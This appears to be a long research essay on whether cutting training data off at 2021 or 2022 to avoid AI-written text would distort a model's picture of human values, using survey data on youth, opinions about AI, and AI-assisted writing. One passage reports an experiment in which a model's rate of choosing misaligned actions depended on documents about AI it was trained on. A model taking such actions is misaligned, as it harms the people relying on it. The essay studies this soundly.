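Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* lists UN projections for July 2026 of 666 million people aged 15–19, 629 million aged 20–24 and 605 million aged 25–29. If these figures also hold for December, 35% of the 1,901 million people aged 15–29 were under 15 at the end of 2021, since everyone in the youngest group was. About three-fifths of those aged 20–24 were under 18 at that time, which brings the share of 15–29-year-olds who were under 18 to 55%. Moving each age group forward and ignoring deaths gives the shares for later years.

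| End of year | Share of 15–29-year-olds who were under 15 at the end of 2021 | Share who were under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35% | 55% |
| 2030 | 62% | 81% |
| 2035 | 94% | 100% |

A cutoff in November 2022 lowers the 2026 figures to about 28% and 48%.

Some people who were under 18 at the cutoff do appear in the archive. A 17-year-old in 2021 may have posted on fan-fiction sites for years, but the archive lacks that person's views at 22.

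The missing group is still a fairly small share of the world's adults. About 644 million people, or 11% of adults, are now aged 18–22. If they differ from other adults by 10 points on a question, leaving them out shifts the overall estimate by 1.1 points, which equals the contamination error under the figures used earlier. By 2035, people who were under 18 at the cutoff will be more than a quarter of adults, and the same 10-point gap would cause an error of over 2.6 points. Contamination will probably have grown by then too.

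A 2022 cutoff leaves out a larger share of people in countries with younger populations. The median age is about 20 in Africa, 33 in Asia and 43 in Europe. The last column of the next table combines Visic's figures with those in *World Population Highlights 2026* (2026), a report on youth by the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA). The calculation treats people aged 15–24 as evenly spread across those ten ages.

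| Country | Under 15 (2026) | Aged 15–24 (2025) | Share of today's adults who were under 18 at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 40.0% | 20.9% | 19% |
| Pakistan | 35.8% | 20.0% | 17% |
| India | 23.8% | 17.5% | 12% |
| Germany | 13.9% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Japan | 11.0% | 9.6% | 6% |

A 10-point gap between the missing adults and the rest would therefore distort an estimate by 1.9 points for Nigeria and 0.6 points for Germany. This difference between younger and older countries will widen, since UN DESA expects the number of Nigerians aged 15–24 to rise from 50 million in 2025 to 69 million in 2050, while Japan's falls from 12 million to 8 million.

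### Video, chat and voice

ITU estimates that 86% of people aged 15–24 are online, compared with 74% of everyone else. But much of what young people express online is not public text. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers, found that about nine in ten used YouTube and more than half used TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Far fewer used Reddit or X, where people mostly write.

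Crawlers miss most of this, as they miss other private messages and recordings. From a video, they usually get only the title and perhaps a caption. This was already true in 2021, so a newer crawl would recover only a small part of what the cutoff removes. Developers could transcribe public videos, but software would have to do most of the transcribing, and a strict rule against AI-processed text would then exclude the transcripts even though the words are a teenager's own.

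### How far apart the generations are

The size of the age gap depends on the question. Pew surveyed 10,441 American adults in March 2022 for *America's Abortion Quandary*, and 74% of those under 30 said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 54% of those aged 65 and over. Gallup's May 2021 poll of about 1,000 Americans found a slightly larger gap on same-sex marriage, which 84% of adults under 35 and 60% of those aged 55 and over supported.

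On other questions, younger and older people hardly differ. In 2021, the Policy Institute at King's College London surveyed about 2,000 UK adults for *Who cares about climate change?* and asked whether environmental problems were serious enough to justify significant changes to people's lifestyles. Agreement was 74% among baby boomers and 71% among the youngest adults. Adjusting an estimate for missing young people on the assumption that they cared more would have moved it in the wrong direction.

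Everyone in these three surveys was at least 17 at the end of 2021. The surveys show how much young adults of that time differed from older ones, which is only a rough guide to people who were then 12. They also cover only two rich countries, which makes them a poor basis for guessing about Nigeria or Pakistan.

### Whether the gap closes

A difference between 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds can have three causes. An age effect is a change that comes with getting older, whenever a person was born. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. A period effect is a change that reaches everyone at once, such as a reaction to a war.

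If the gap is purely an age effect, a cutoff loses little, because the archive already contains people who were 20 in 2021 or earlier. Today's 20-year-olds think as those people did at that age and will later think as their elders do, so giving more weight to the archive's youngest writers would be enough. If the gap is a cohort effect, the people with the new views will keep them as they age, and the error will grow as they replace older generations. If a period effect has changed everyone's views since 2021, the archive is also out of date about the people it covers, and adding only young people's writing would not fix that.

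Surveys cannot fully separate the three, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. Suppose that support rises by k points with each year of age, falls by k with each calendar year and rises by k with each later year of birth. The total is

k × (age − survey year + birth year) = 0

so these three trends cancel exactly, and no survey can detect them or rule them out. Following the same people for decades does not help, since they get older exactly as fast as the calendar advances. Researchers have to assume something from outside the data, for instance that growing older has no effect of its own on the opinion in question.

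Survey figures can still sometimes help separate generational replacement from people changing their minds. Gallup measured American support for same-sex marriage at 27% in 1996 and 70% in 2021. About two-fifths of adults in 2021 had not yet reached adulthood in 1996. Even if nearly all of them were in favour and nearly everyone who had died was against, replacement alone could barely produce such a rise, so many people must have changed their minds. Yet support among young and old still differed by 24 points in 2021. An archive from 1996 would have misrepresented the 2021 views of young people and many of their parents.

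Trends in values can also reverse. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, traced 40 countries through up to four rounds of the World Values Survey and confirmed reversals in six, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe. Generations replace each other slowly, so a sharp reversal within a few years is more likely to be a period effect. These reversals are a reason not to estimate the missing younger people's views by extending old trends.

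### Which age groups models resemble

Models trained mostly on old text have matched older people's opinions slightly less well than younger people's. In Santurkar and colleagues' comparison of nine models with American polls, people aged 65 and over had the lowest score of the four age groups in seven models. The untuned model davinci scored 0.795 with adults under 30 and 0.770 with the oldest group, and no model's gap between these groups was larger than 0.029. Scores varied more with politics than with age. The tuned model text-davinci-003, for example, scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people, but 0.700 with the youngest adults and 0.698 with the oldest.

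OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards the young less than its untuned ones did. This suggests that the lean comes from the web text, or from the score itself, which favours groups whose answers are evenly divided. The raters' ages are a less likely explanation, although almost none of the people who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model were 65 or over.

In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) made the most direct test of whether language models' values are closer to those of some age groups than others. They put questions from the World Values Survey to six models, wording each question eight ways, and compared the answers with those of six age groups in 62 countries. For each of 13 topics, they ranked the age groups from closest to the model to furthest and fitted a line through the ranks from youngest to oldest. A positive slope means that the model was generally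 closer to younger people. Slopes for the United States were mostly positive. The pattern was similar in China but less clear in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

Ranks don't show the size of the difference. A model that is 10.0 units from the youngest group and 10.5 from the oldest gets the same slope as one that is 1 unit from the youngest and 10 from the oldest, as long as the age groups are in the same order. On some questions, a model was far from every age group. *The Generation Gap* treats this distance as a side issue, but it may matter more than the slope.

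Newer models have the same small lean towards younger people's views, or a smaller one. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, applied Santurkar and colleagues' score to models from five families. The models averaged 85.1% for ages 18–29 and 82.7% for 65 and over, while Claude 3.5 scored 92.5% and 92.1%. A model can resemble the young in its views without favouring them. In *BiasLab* (2026), nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when judging statements about whom organisations should hire.

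The young respondents in all these comparisons have since aged. Santurkar and colleagues' polls ran from 2017 to 2021, so the adults under 30 who answered them are now about 23 to 38. Most of the World Values Survey answers date from about the same period. The results therefore don't measure the views of today's 18-year-olds, and a model could match the young adults of 2019 very well because the archive contains so much of their writing.

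A cutoff would add to a delay that some evidence suggests already exists. Daryani and colleagues asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate each country's survey answers without naming a year. On average, the estimates best matched a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one, though this figure is rough because survey rounds are several years apart. When the researchers did name years, the models reproduced only about half to two-thirds of the change in the ten countries whose answers had moved steadily in one direction.

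Telling a model to answer as a 20-year-old is not a reliable fix. In *The Generation Gap*, adding an age and country to the prompt did not bring ChatGPT's answers closer to those of Americans of that age on eight of the 13 topics. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites research in which simulated respondents' answers came close to survey averages but misrepresented how people's traits relate to their answers, sometimes reversing the direction of the relationship.

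### The cohort that uses AI most

Supporters of a cutoff can answer that younger people are the least suitable source of uncontaminated values because so many of them use chatbots. In a Pew survey of 5,123 American adults in early 2025, 58% of those under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey of teenagers later that year, 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. These figures are probably higher now.

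Some of this use goes well beyond homework. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes young people who use Character.AI's characters for comfort, play and working out who they are. A 14-year-old who rehearses an identity with a chatbot may be influenced more by it than a 50-year-old who asks it to shorten an email. Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect of ordinary conversations on voters' attitudes, but they tested adults, and only briefly.

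The earlier formula shows when this objection holds. With AI shaping 24% of the newer text, adding a missing group's writing improved the estimate if the group differed from everyone else by more than about 1 point. If AI has shaped 60% of what young people write, that threshold rises to 2.7 points. A 20-point gap like the one on abortion is still far above that. On a question like the British one about lifestyles, where the gap was 3 points, leaving young people out would do about as well as including them. For the objection to hold on abortion, AI would have to shift the views in that 60% by more than 33 points in one direction.

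There is also disagreement about whether to exclude opinions that chatbots have influenced, which numbers alone cannot settle. If a chatbot rewrites a teenager's essay so that it argues for something else, the essay is bad evidence of what the teenager thinks. But if the teenager talks to a chatbot for a year and ends up with a new opinion, the opinion is real, as it would be if it came from a teacher or a film. Excluding it protects the model from a feedback loop but misreports what the person believes. Researchers could at least compare the views of the 36% of teenagers who did not use chatbots with the views of those who did, although the two groups surely differ in other ways.

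### Asking them directly

Researchers could fill most of this gap without interviewing children. The 644 million people aged 18–22 can consent for themselves, and supervised interviews would satisfy a verified-human rule, though not a strict date cutoff. Existing surveys reach too few people in this age group. According to Liu, Kaneko and Chu, the World Values Survey has more than 1,000 respondents per country. In Germany, a sample of 1,000 adults would include about 57 people aged 18–22, which would give a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Interviewing 400 people in this age group would reduce it to 5 points.

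Even a few such surveys might help considerably. Kambhatla and colleagues trained a simple statistical correction on real survey results and applied it to models' estimates of opinion. One to ten examples, each showing how one group answered one question, were enough to be useful. However, the correction made estimates worse for some groups, and it changes only the estimates, not the values a model acts on.

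Many of the people who rate models' answers are young adults. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), about 44% of 1,095 raters were between 18 and 30, and only 4% were over 60. A strict date cutoff on value data would exclude such ratings, which are one of the few sources with many young adults.

There is little data for checking how well a model represents the views of people under 18. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared models imitating various groups with the World Values Survey, but had to leave out the model imitating teenagers because the survey interviews only adults. Researchers can poll minors, but American rules for federally funded research generally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. An ethics board can sometimes waive the parent's permission. In the European Union, teenagers can consent to an online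 service's use of their data from 16, or from as young as 13 in countries that have lowered the age.

Requiring parental permission protects children, but it also affects who takes part. A 15-year-old who has lost the family's faith, or who is gay and has not told anyone at home, has good reason to avoid a survey that a parent must approve. Interviewers can reduce the problem by promising not to show parents the answers. They can also ask 18-year-olds what they believed at 15, although people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

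## Public moral views about AI since 2022

People of all ages have changed their answers to moral questions about AI since 2022, as chatbots became part of ordinary life, so an old archive misses more than the current opinions of young adults. But many of these questions are much older than chatbots, and an archive that ends in 2021 contains plenty of writing about them.

### What people thought before ChatGPT

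Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is about artificial workers who revolt against the people who made them. In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with his operating system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam considered in 1964 whether robots might deserve civil rights, and Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that people should treat robots as servants to whom they owe nothing. A model trained on such text could give a decent account of the arguments for and against AI rights.

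In 2016 researchers at MIT launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most favoured saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors chose to take part, and many were young, educated men. The dilemmas also concern what a machine may do to people, so the answers are little evidence of how people think a machine may be treated.

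The Sentience Institute, an American non-profit, first ran its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in November and December 2021 with 1,232 US adults. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) describe AIMS as the first nationally representative survey on sentient AI. About 75% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs, meaning AIs that can have experiences such as pleasure or pain, deserve respect. About 48% would include them in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. An archive that stops at the end of 2021 almost certainly lacks those results. It would also miss the June 2022 argument over Google engineer Blake Lemoine's public claim that a chatbot the company was developing was sentient. An archive that stops in November 2022 would include both.

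People held moral views about AI before 2022, but only since then have large numbers of people formed opinions by using these systems. In *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026), AIMS researcher Jacy Reese Anthis says, "Opinions are changing because AI is no longer just science fiction for people." This cannot be the whole explanation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily. The other half must have got their opinions from news, work or other people.

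### Whether AI can be wronged

The Sentience Institute has run its AIMS survey five times, most recently with 1,344 adults in November 2026. It asked a new sample the same 86 questions each time, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The figures below come from Gault, the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

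| Opinion | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | 37% |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Governments should ban the development of sentient AI | 58% | 69% |
| Sentient AIs will be harmful to people | 69% | 82% |
| Some existing AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |

The percentages for agree-or-disagree items exclude people who answered "no opinion", so the share of all adults who agree is somewhat lower.

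Support for a ban rose gradually, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in the Sentience Institute's spring 2023 survey and 66% in 2024, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis. By 2026 people were more afraid of AI and less willing to protect it. Gault reports that only 31% supported legal rights for AI and 85% wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans. Since 64% also thought that sentient AIs deserve respect, at least about half of respondents must have wanted sentient AI to be both respected and subservient. A model that learned only the average answer to each question would miss that combination.

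In every row of the table, the larger side in 2021 was still the larger side in 2026. A model that learned the 2021 answers would usually choose the side most Americans are on now, but it would misestimate how many people disagree. For example, it would predict an almost even split on including AI in the moral circle, when Americans are now against it by close to two to one.

Some of the change may also come from people picturing something different when they hear the question. In 2021 "sentient AI" probably brought to mind a film robot or a voice assistant, and in 2026 it more likely brings to mind a customer service chatbot. Someone who still thinks the film robot should be free might therefore answer differently without having changed any moral principle.

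### A worked comparison

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned, 18% were more excited, and 45% felt both equally. By June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. A dataset frozen at the end of 2021 would therefore understate the June 2026 share of Americans who were more concerned by 15 points, and "equally both" would wrongly appear to be the most common answer.

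The 2021 question began with a sentence explaining what AI programs do, which might have affected the answers. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the wording and results for each wave. The December 2022 survey used the present wording and found 38% of respondents more concerned than excited, so the change in wording explains little of the rise. That survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and concern had reached 52% by the following summer. A text cutoff in November 2022 would therefore miss almost as much of the rise as one in 2021.

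The archive would be wrong about age groups too. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these shares of people who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

In 2021 the youngest adults were the least concerned, 12 points below the oldest. The gap is now 4 points, and the youngest are more concerned than people aged 50–64. This undermines one remedy for missing young people, which is to give extra weight to the youngest writers in the archive. Using the under-30s of 2021 to stand in for those of 2026 would put their concern at 31%, 24 points too low. The extra weight would also pull the overall estimate down, further from the current figure.

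A later cutoff would have helped with some of these errors. Among people over 30, concern rose almost entirely before the summer of 2023, so text up to the end of that year would reflect most of the increase. Concern among people under 30 kept rising after that, with a dip in 2024.

### Opinions that hardly moved

The last row of the AIMS table changed by only one point in five years, well within the margin of error. On that question, a frozen dataset would still be accurate, at least about the public. On related questions, more people thought AI had emotions and feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but the figures had fallen back by 2026.

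People are also much more likely to be unsure whether sentient AIs already exist than to believe that they do. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis reported that in 2024, 17% thought sentient AIs already existed, 45% thought they did not, and 38% were unsure. A model that learned only the share who said yes would not learn that more than a third of people were undecided.

Opinion about AI in medicine also stayed steady, but because changes among younger and older Americans largely cancelled out. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 37% of US adults expected AI to improve patients' health and 36% expected it to make health worse, much the same as in 2022. Over that period, the share of under-30s who expected worse health rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of people over 65 who expected better health rose by 8 points to 42%. Data from 2022 would therefore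 give a good estimate for Americans as a whole but a poor one for either age group.

### Companions and replicas of the dead

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports on Global Dialogues, seven surveys in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It found that 54% considered AI companions acceptable for lonely people, 17% considered AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11% would personally consider such a relationship. But 73% wanted adults to discourage children from becoming attached to AI. Parents were nonetheless more likely than other adults to use AI companions themselves (54.5% against 42.2%).

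Many of these opinions clearly come from using AI. About 36% of participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Agnew, the project's research director, quotes some of their reasons, including "she understood exactly what I meant". No one could have written that with much conviction about a 2021 voice assistant, though a few users of early companion apps wrote similar things.

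Estimates of how many people have AI companions depend heavily on the survey question. Gottfried and colleagues found that 4% of US adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American internet users have social interactions with AI. The second survey's question is broader, but a model trained on articles about both surveys could easily treat their results as contradictory.

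Imitations of the dead also appear in older text. In a 2013 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a widow talks to a copy of her partner made from his messages. In July 2021 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that Joshua Barbeau had used a chatbot to imitate his fiancée eight years after her death. Both the episode and the article deal with whether such a copy helps or harms the mourner.

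In 2025 the family of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead, played an AI-generated video of him at the killer's sentencing in Arizona. In it, he forgave the man in words his sister had written. A poll question about "AI replicas of the dead" would not show what people think of this video, because the answer may depend on whether the dead person agreed, who chose the words and who is listening.

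### Consent to training on people's work

Before ChatGPT, the people who argued about training AI on people's work were mostly those already affected by it. Photographers objected in 2019 when IBM used their online pictures to train face recognition, and programmers objected in 2021 when GitHub released a coding assistant trained on public code. Far more people got involved once chatbots could imitate them. More than 10,000 writers signed a July 2023 open letter from the Authors Guild asking AI companies to get writers' permission and pay them, though the signatures don't show what share of all writers agree.

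This question has a sampling problem that the others lack, because a person's answer can determine whether that person is in the data. Suppose that half of all writers think it wrong to train on their work without permission, and that half of those keep their writing out of a new collection. If the developer respects those refusals, the collection will include 25 writers who object and 50 who do not for every 100 writers, so the share who object will appear to be 33% instead of 50%.

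An archive from 2021 avoids this bias because few people had thought of opting out by then. But it includes text from people who were never asked for permission, some of whom would now refuse. Anyone who favours a cutoff because it protects human values has to explain why it is acceptable to ignore the value these people place on consent. Surveys offer a way around the problem, because a person can agree to state an objection in an interview without agreeing to let a model be trained on their novel.

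### Delegating decisions and slowing development

How much Americans would let AI do depends on the task. In the survey by Yam and colleagues, 26% would let AI translate for a patient on its own, and another 52% would allow it with a final human review. For decisions on insurance claims, 5% would let AI act alone and 46% wanted it to have no part. Writers before 2022 had discussed whether computers should make such decisions, but they had little reason to distinguish translation from insurance claims, since few patients had been offered AI for either.

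In Global Dialogues, 37% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and 58% trusted chatbots more than elected representatives. These results may reflect a low opinion of politicians as much as a high opinion of AI. Participants who thought AI could make better decisions also did not necessarily want it to govern.

Recent polls largely agree that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 63% held this view, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly, and in a slightly later poll, majorities of Democrats, Independents and Republicans said it was too fast. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human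 survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. AIMS respondents support a ban on sentient AI specifically, which would leave most current uses alone. A model trained only on text about older proposals to ban autonomous weapons or conscious machines could miss this middle position, because calls to slow AI were uncommon before it began advancing quickly.

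### Which countries the polls cover

AIMS and the Pew surveys cover only the United States, where people are unusually pessimistic about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more positive on average than people in Europe and North America. According to the New Zealand edition (Ipsos, 2026), AI products excited 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific countries and made 52% nervous, compared with 29% and 65% in North America. Correcting an archive with American polls alone would therefore lead a model to overestimate pessimism about AI in much of the world.

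One Ipsos finding does match Pew's. Attitudes across the countries Ipsos surveyed shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 waves and have changed little since. This suggests that the American jump was part of a wider shift. Both of the usual cutoff dates fall just before that shift, so text from before either date misses it.

The four regions in the Ipsos comparison do not include Africa or the Middle East. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which combines Ipsos and Pew with several other surveys, covers about 30 countries and so leaves out most of the world's nations. Online panels in poorer countries also tend to miss rural people and those with little schooling.

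Global Dialogues covers more places, but with few participants in each. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes its fourth round, which had 1,052 participants in 68 countries, or about 15 per country. A sample of 15 is too small to estimate public opinion in a country such as Kenya. The participants also seem to be unusually keen users of AI. Two-thirds of them turned to it for emotional support at least monthly, while only a tenth of US adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey had ever done so. National differences could explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it. The Collective Intelligence Project calls the sample representative, but the results on companions and trust are probably more accurate for people who already like using AI than for the general public.

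### The circularity

Developers have more reason to keep AI-shaped text out of training data on moral questions about AI than on any other questions. They decide how a chatbot responds when a user asks whether it has feelings, whether it makes a good friend, or whether people should slow AI development. Millions of users read these responses, and some repeat them online. If the next model is trained on those posts, it may learn a company's chosen wording as if it were the public's considered opinion, even if nobody planned it. The company also has a stake in the outcome, because it can sell AI companions and automated decisions more easily if the public accepts them.

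The effect on behaviour could be considerable. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing documents about AI changed how often a model chose misaligned actions, which suggests that what models read about AI affects how they act. Yet older text is least useful on questions about AI. A cutoff keeps the model from learning views about AI that AI itself has influenced, but the opinions that remain come from people who mostly had not used a chatbot.

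The two errors can be compared on Pew's question, where the old answers are 15 points off. Aldahoul and colleagues found that a chatbot moved voters' attitudes by more than 10 points only when they had told it to argue for one side. Take 10 points as a harsh estimate of how far AI shifts the views in text it has shaped. If it has shaped 24% of the newer text, the estimate is off by 2.4 points after one round of training, and by about 3.2 points after many. To produce an error of 15 points after many rounds, AI would have to shape 60% of the text:

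0.6 × 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 15

A cutoff is therefore probably the worse choice on this question. The calculation makes newer text look somewhat better than it is, because it assumes that people who write about AI online resemble the public in everything except AI's influence. For the belief that current AIs are sentient, a cutoff is much better, because the old answers are off by only a point.

Direct evidence that chatbots sway opinions about AI is weaker than one would expect from the argument. In Global Dialogues, 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to AI and 4.8% felt less certain. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 22% of American users said they had felt manipulated. Both findings rely on people's own impressions, which could be wrong in either direction, since people often don't notice when they have been persuaded. Neither finding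 is specifically about beliefs about AI.

In the AIMS trends, support for AI welfare fell as chatbot use spread. This is evidence against one version of the worry, that ordinary use persuades people that chatbots have feelings and deserve rights. But chatbots that deny having feelings could have contributed to that fall, or helped to keep belief in current sentience at 17%. An experiment could test for this effect by randomly assigning people a chatbot that denies having feelings, claims to have them or says it is unsure, and then asking them the AIMS questions some weeks later.

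### Asking people without AI

Developers can respond to this circularity by asking people what they think of AI instead of learning it from the web. In a face-to-face interview, nobody can paste in a chatbot's answer, and the interviewer can see who is speaking. The AIMS survey is preregistered, meaning the researchers publish their questions and planned analysis before they collect answers. This stops them from choosing a flattering analysis afterwards, but it doesn't keep AI out of the answers. Neither method removes opinions that people acquired from chatbots, but both avoid chatbot-written web text and the risk that a few prolific or automated accounts outweigh everyone else.

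AI cannot replace the human respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of "digital twins", simulated versions of real people, estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Using digital twins here would also bring back the circularity, because an AI would be supplying the public's opinion of AI.

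Recruiting real people does not guarantee a good sample either. In 2024 Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS questions to their usual sample of 1,099 Americans and to 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 66% in the usual sample and 57% in the Prolific group. This 9-point gap is slightly larger than the 8-point rise in the usual sample since 2021. In the Prolific group 64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample, and such differences are a common problem when a study about technology recruits online.

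Differences in age, income, politics, exposure to AI and the other traits the researchers measured explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI, so reweighting would not have closed it. A developer who wanted to know how Americans think AI should be treated would need a good sample from the start. To learn what Nigerians think, the developer would have to commission one.

For these questions, removing only recent web text about AI would work better than excluding all text after a certain date. Tice and colleagues did something similar, though they removed AI documents of every date. Developers could then add recent interviews on the same subjects. They would lose some good human arguments along with the chatbots' phrases, but the model would still learn from people's own statements that most Americans now want sentient AI banned and that this majority has grown since 2021.

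## People who write with AI assistance, including disabled writers

A strict rule against AI text would exclude a letter that someone wrote and a chatbot corrected for grammar, as well as a letter that a chatbot wrote and someone signed without reading. How many people the rule would leave out depends on who uses AI to write, and whether it would protect anything depends on how the AI affects those people's opinions.

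### Estimating AI use from word counts

It is hard to tell whether one particular document had AI help. It is easier to estimate how many documents in a large collection did, because chatbots overuse certain words. Let p be the share of unassisted documents that contain such a word, r the share of assisted documents that contain it, and β the share of documents with AI help. If q is the share of all documents that contain the word, the earlier correction for a detector's errors applies here too:

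β = (q − p) / (r − p)

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) applied this method to 1.19 million papers published between 2017 and 2025. They estimated p by extending each word's trend from 2018–2022. Nobody can observe r, so they set it to 1, its highest possible value, which gives the lowest β that fits the data. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%, so at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25% had AI help. Counting papers that contain any word from a long list, instead of one particular word, brings the true r close to 1, so the lower bound is close to the real share.

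By this method, 89% of the papers from December 2025 contained some AI-assisted writing, up from an average of 19% in 2023. For passages of about 255 words, the December figure was 68% in discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32% in methods sections.

The estimate assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its old trend for three years. Some writers may have picked up words that chatbots use often, and others now avoid them. Kousha (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, adds that word counts cannot distinguish text that AI wrote from text it only edited.

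Surveys suggest that using AI to edit is more common than using it to draft. In a 2023–24 survey of 816 researchers, listed by Holzwarth and colleagues, 50% used AI to fix grammar or rephrase and 21% to draft paragraphs from their ideas. In a 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, 28% had used it to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Drafting has probably become more common since. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents used AI for some kind of writing assistance.

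*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to estimate the share of text outside science that AI had written or substantially changed. By late 2024, that share was about 18% in 687,241 complaints to an American financial regulator, up to 24% in corporate press releases and 14% in United Nations press releases. The complaints are the closest of these to value data, since people write them to explain why they think a company treated them unfairly. The figures are two years old, and the shares are probably higher now.

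### Which writers use AI most

Isley and colleagues, who found very few false positives when they tested commercial detectors, also measured AI use among applicants to the same American master's programme. In the 2025 cycle, 56% submitted at least one essay that the detector GPTZero labelled AI-written with high confidence, a label that also covers human drafts rewritten by AI. The application form required them all to declare that they had not used generative AI.

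| Writing | Group with more AI use | Group with less |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | 72%, countries without a native English-speaking majority | 37%, countries with one |
| Applicants with an AI-written essay, 2025 | 69.3%, international | 38.6%, domestic |
| Text of financial complaints, 2024 | 18.2%, highly urban areas | 10.9%, other areas |
| Text of financial complaints, 2024 | 19.9%, areas with fewer graduates | 17.4%, areas with more |
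| Text of small firms' job posts, 2023 | 10–15% in some roles, firms founded after 2015 | Under 5%, firms founded before 1980 |

The first two rows suggest that people writing in a second language use AI far more, but neither measures first language directly. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) notes that a researcher in the United States may have learned English late, and that native speakers may be better at removing a chatbot's telltale words. The word-count method is also less precise for English-speaking countries, because 92% of their papers already contained a marker word in 2022, which left little room for an increase. Its estimate for Britain is 28%, with a standard error of 7 points. The applicants' figures come from a detector and do not have this problem.

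The complaint figures describe neighbourhoods, so they do not prove that the less educated people in them use AI more. If those people do, a rule against AI text would remove more of the complaints by people who find formal letters hard to write.

Even a perfect detector would therefore change the mix of authors. Countries with an English-speaking majority supplied 32% of the biomedical papers that Holzwarth and colleagues sorted by country. If that share held in 2025, removing every AI-assisted paper would raise it to 51%. Judging from the overall rate, about 57% of the master's applicants were international. Removing everyone with an AI-written essay would lower that share to about 40%.

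Some of the lost text might never have existed without AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that researchers posted more papers after they started using AI. The increase was 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, for researchers likely writing in a second language, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, and people may start using AI when they have more to publish.

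### Disabled writers

There is little evidence about disabled people who write with AI. Most of it comes from interviews, case reports and posts by people who chose to discuss the subject, so it can show what some of them use AI for but not how many use it in those ways.

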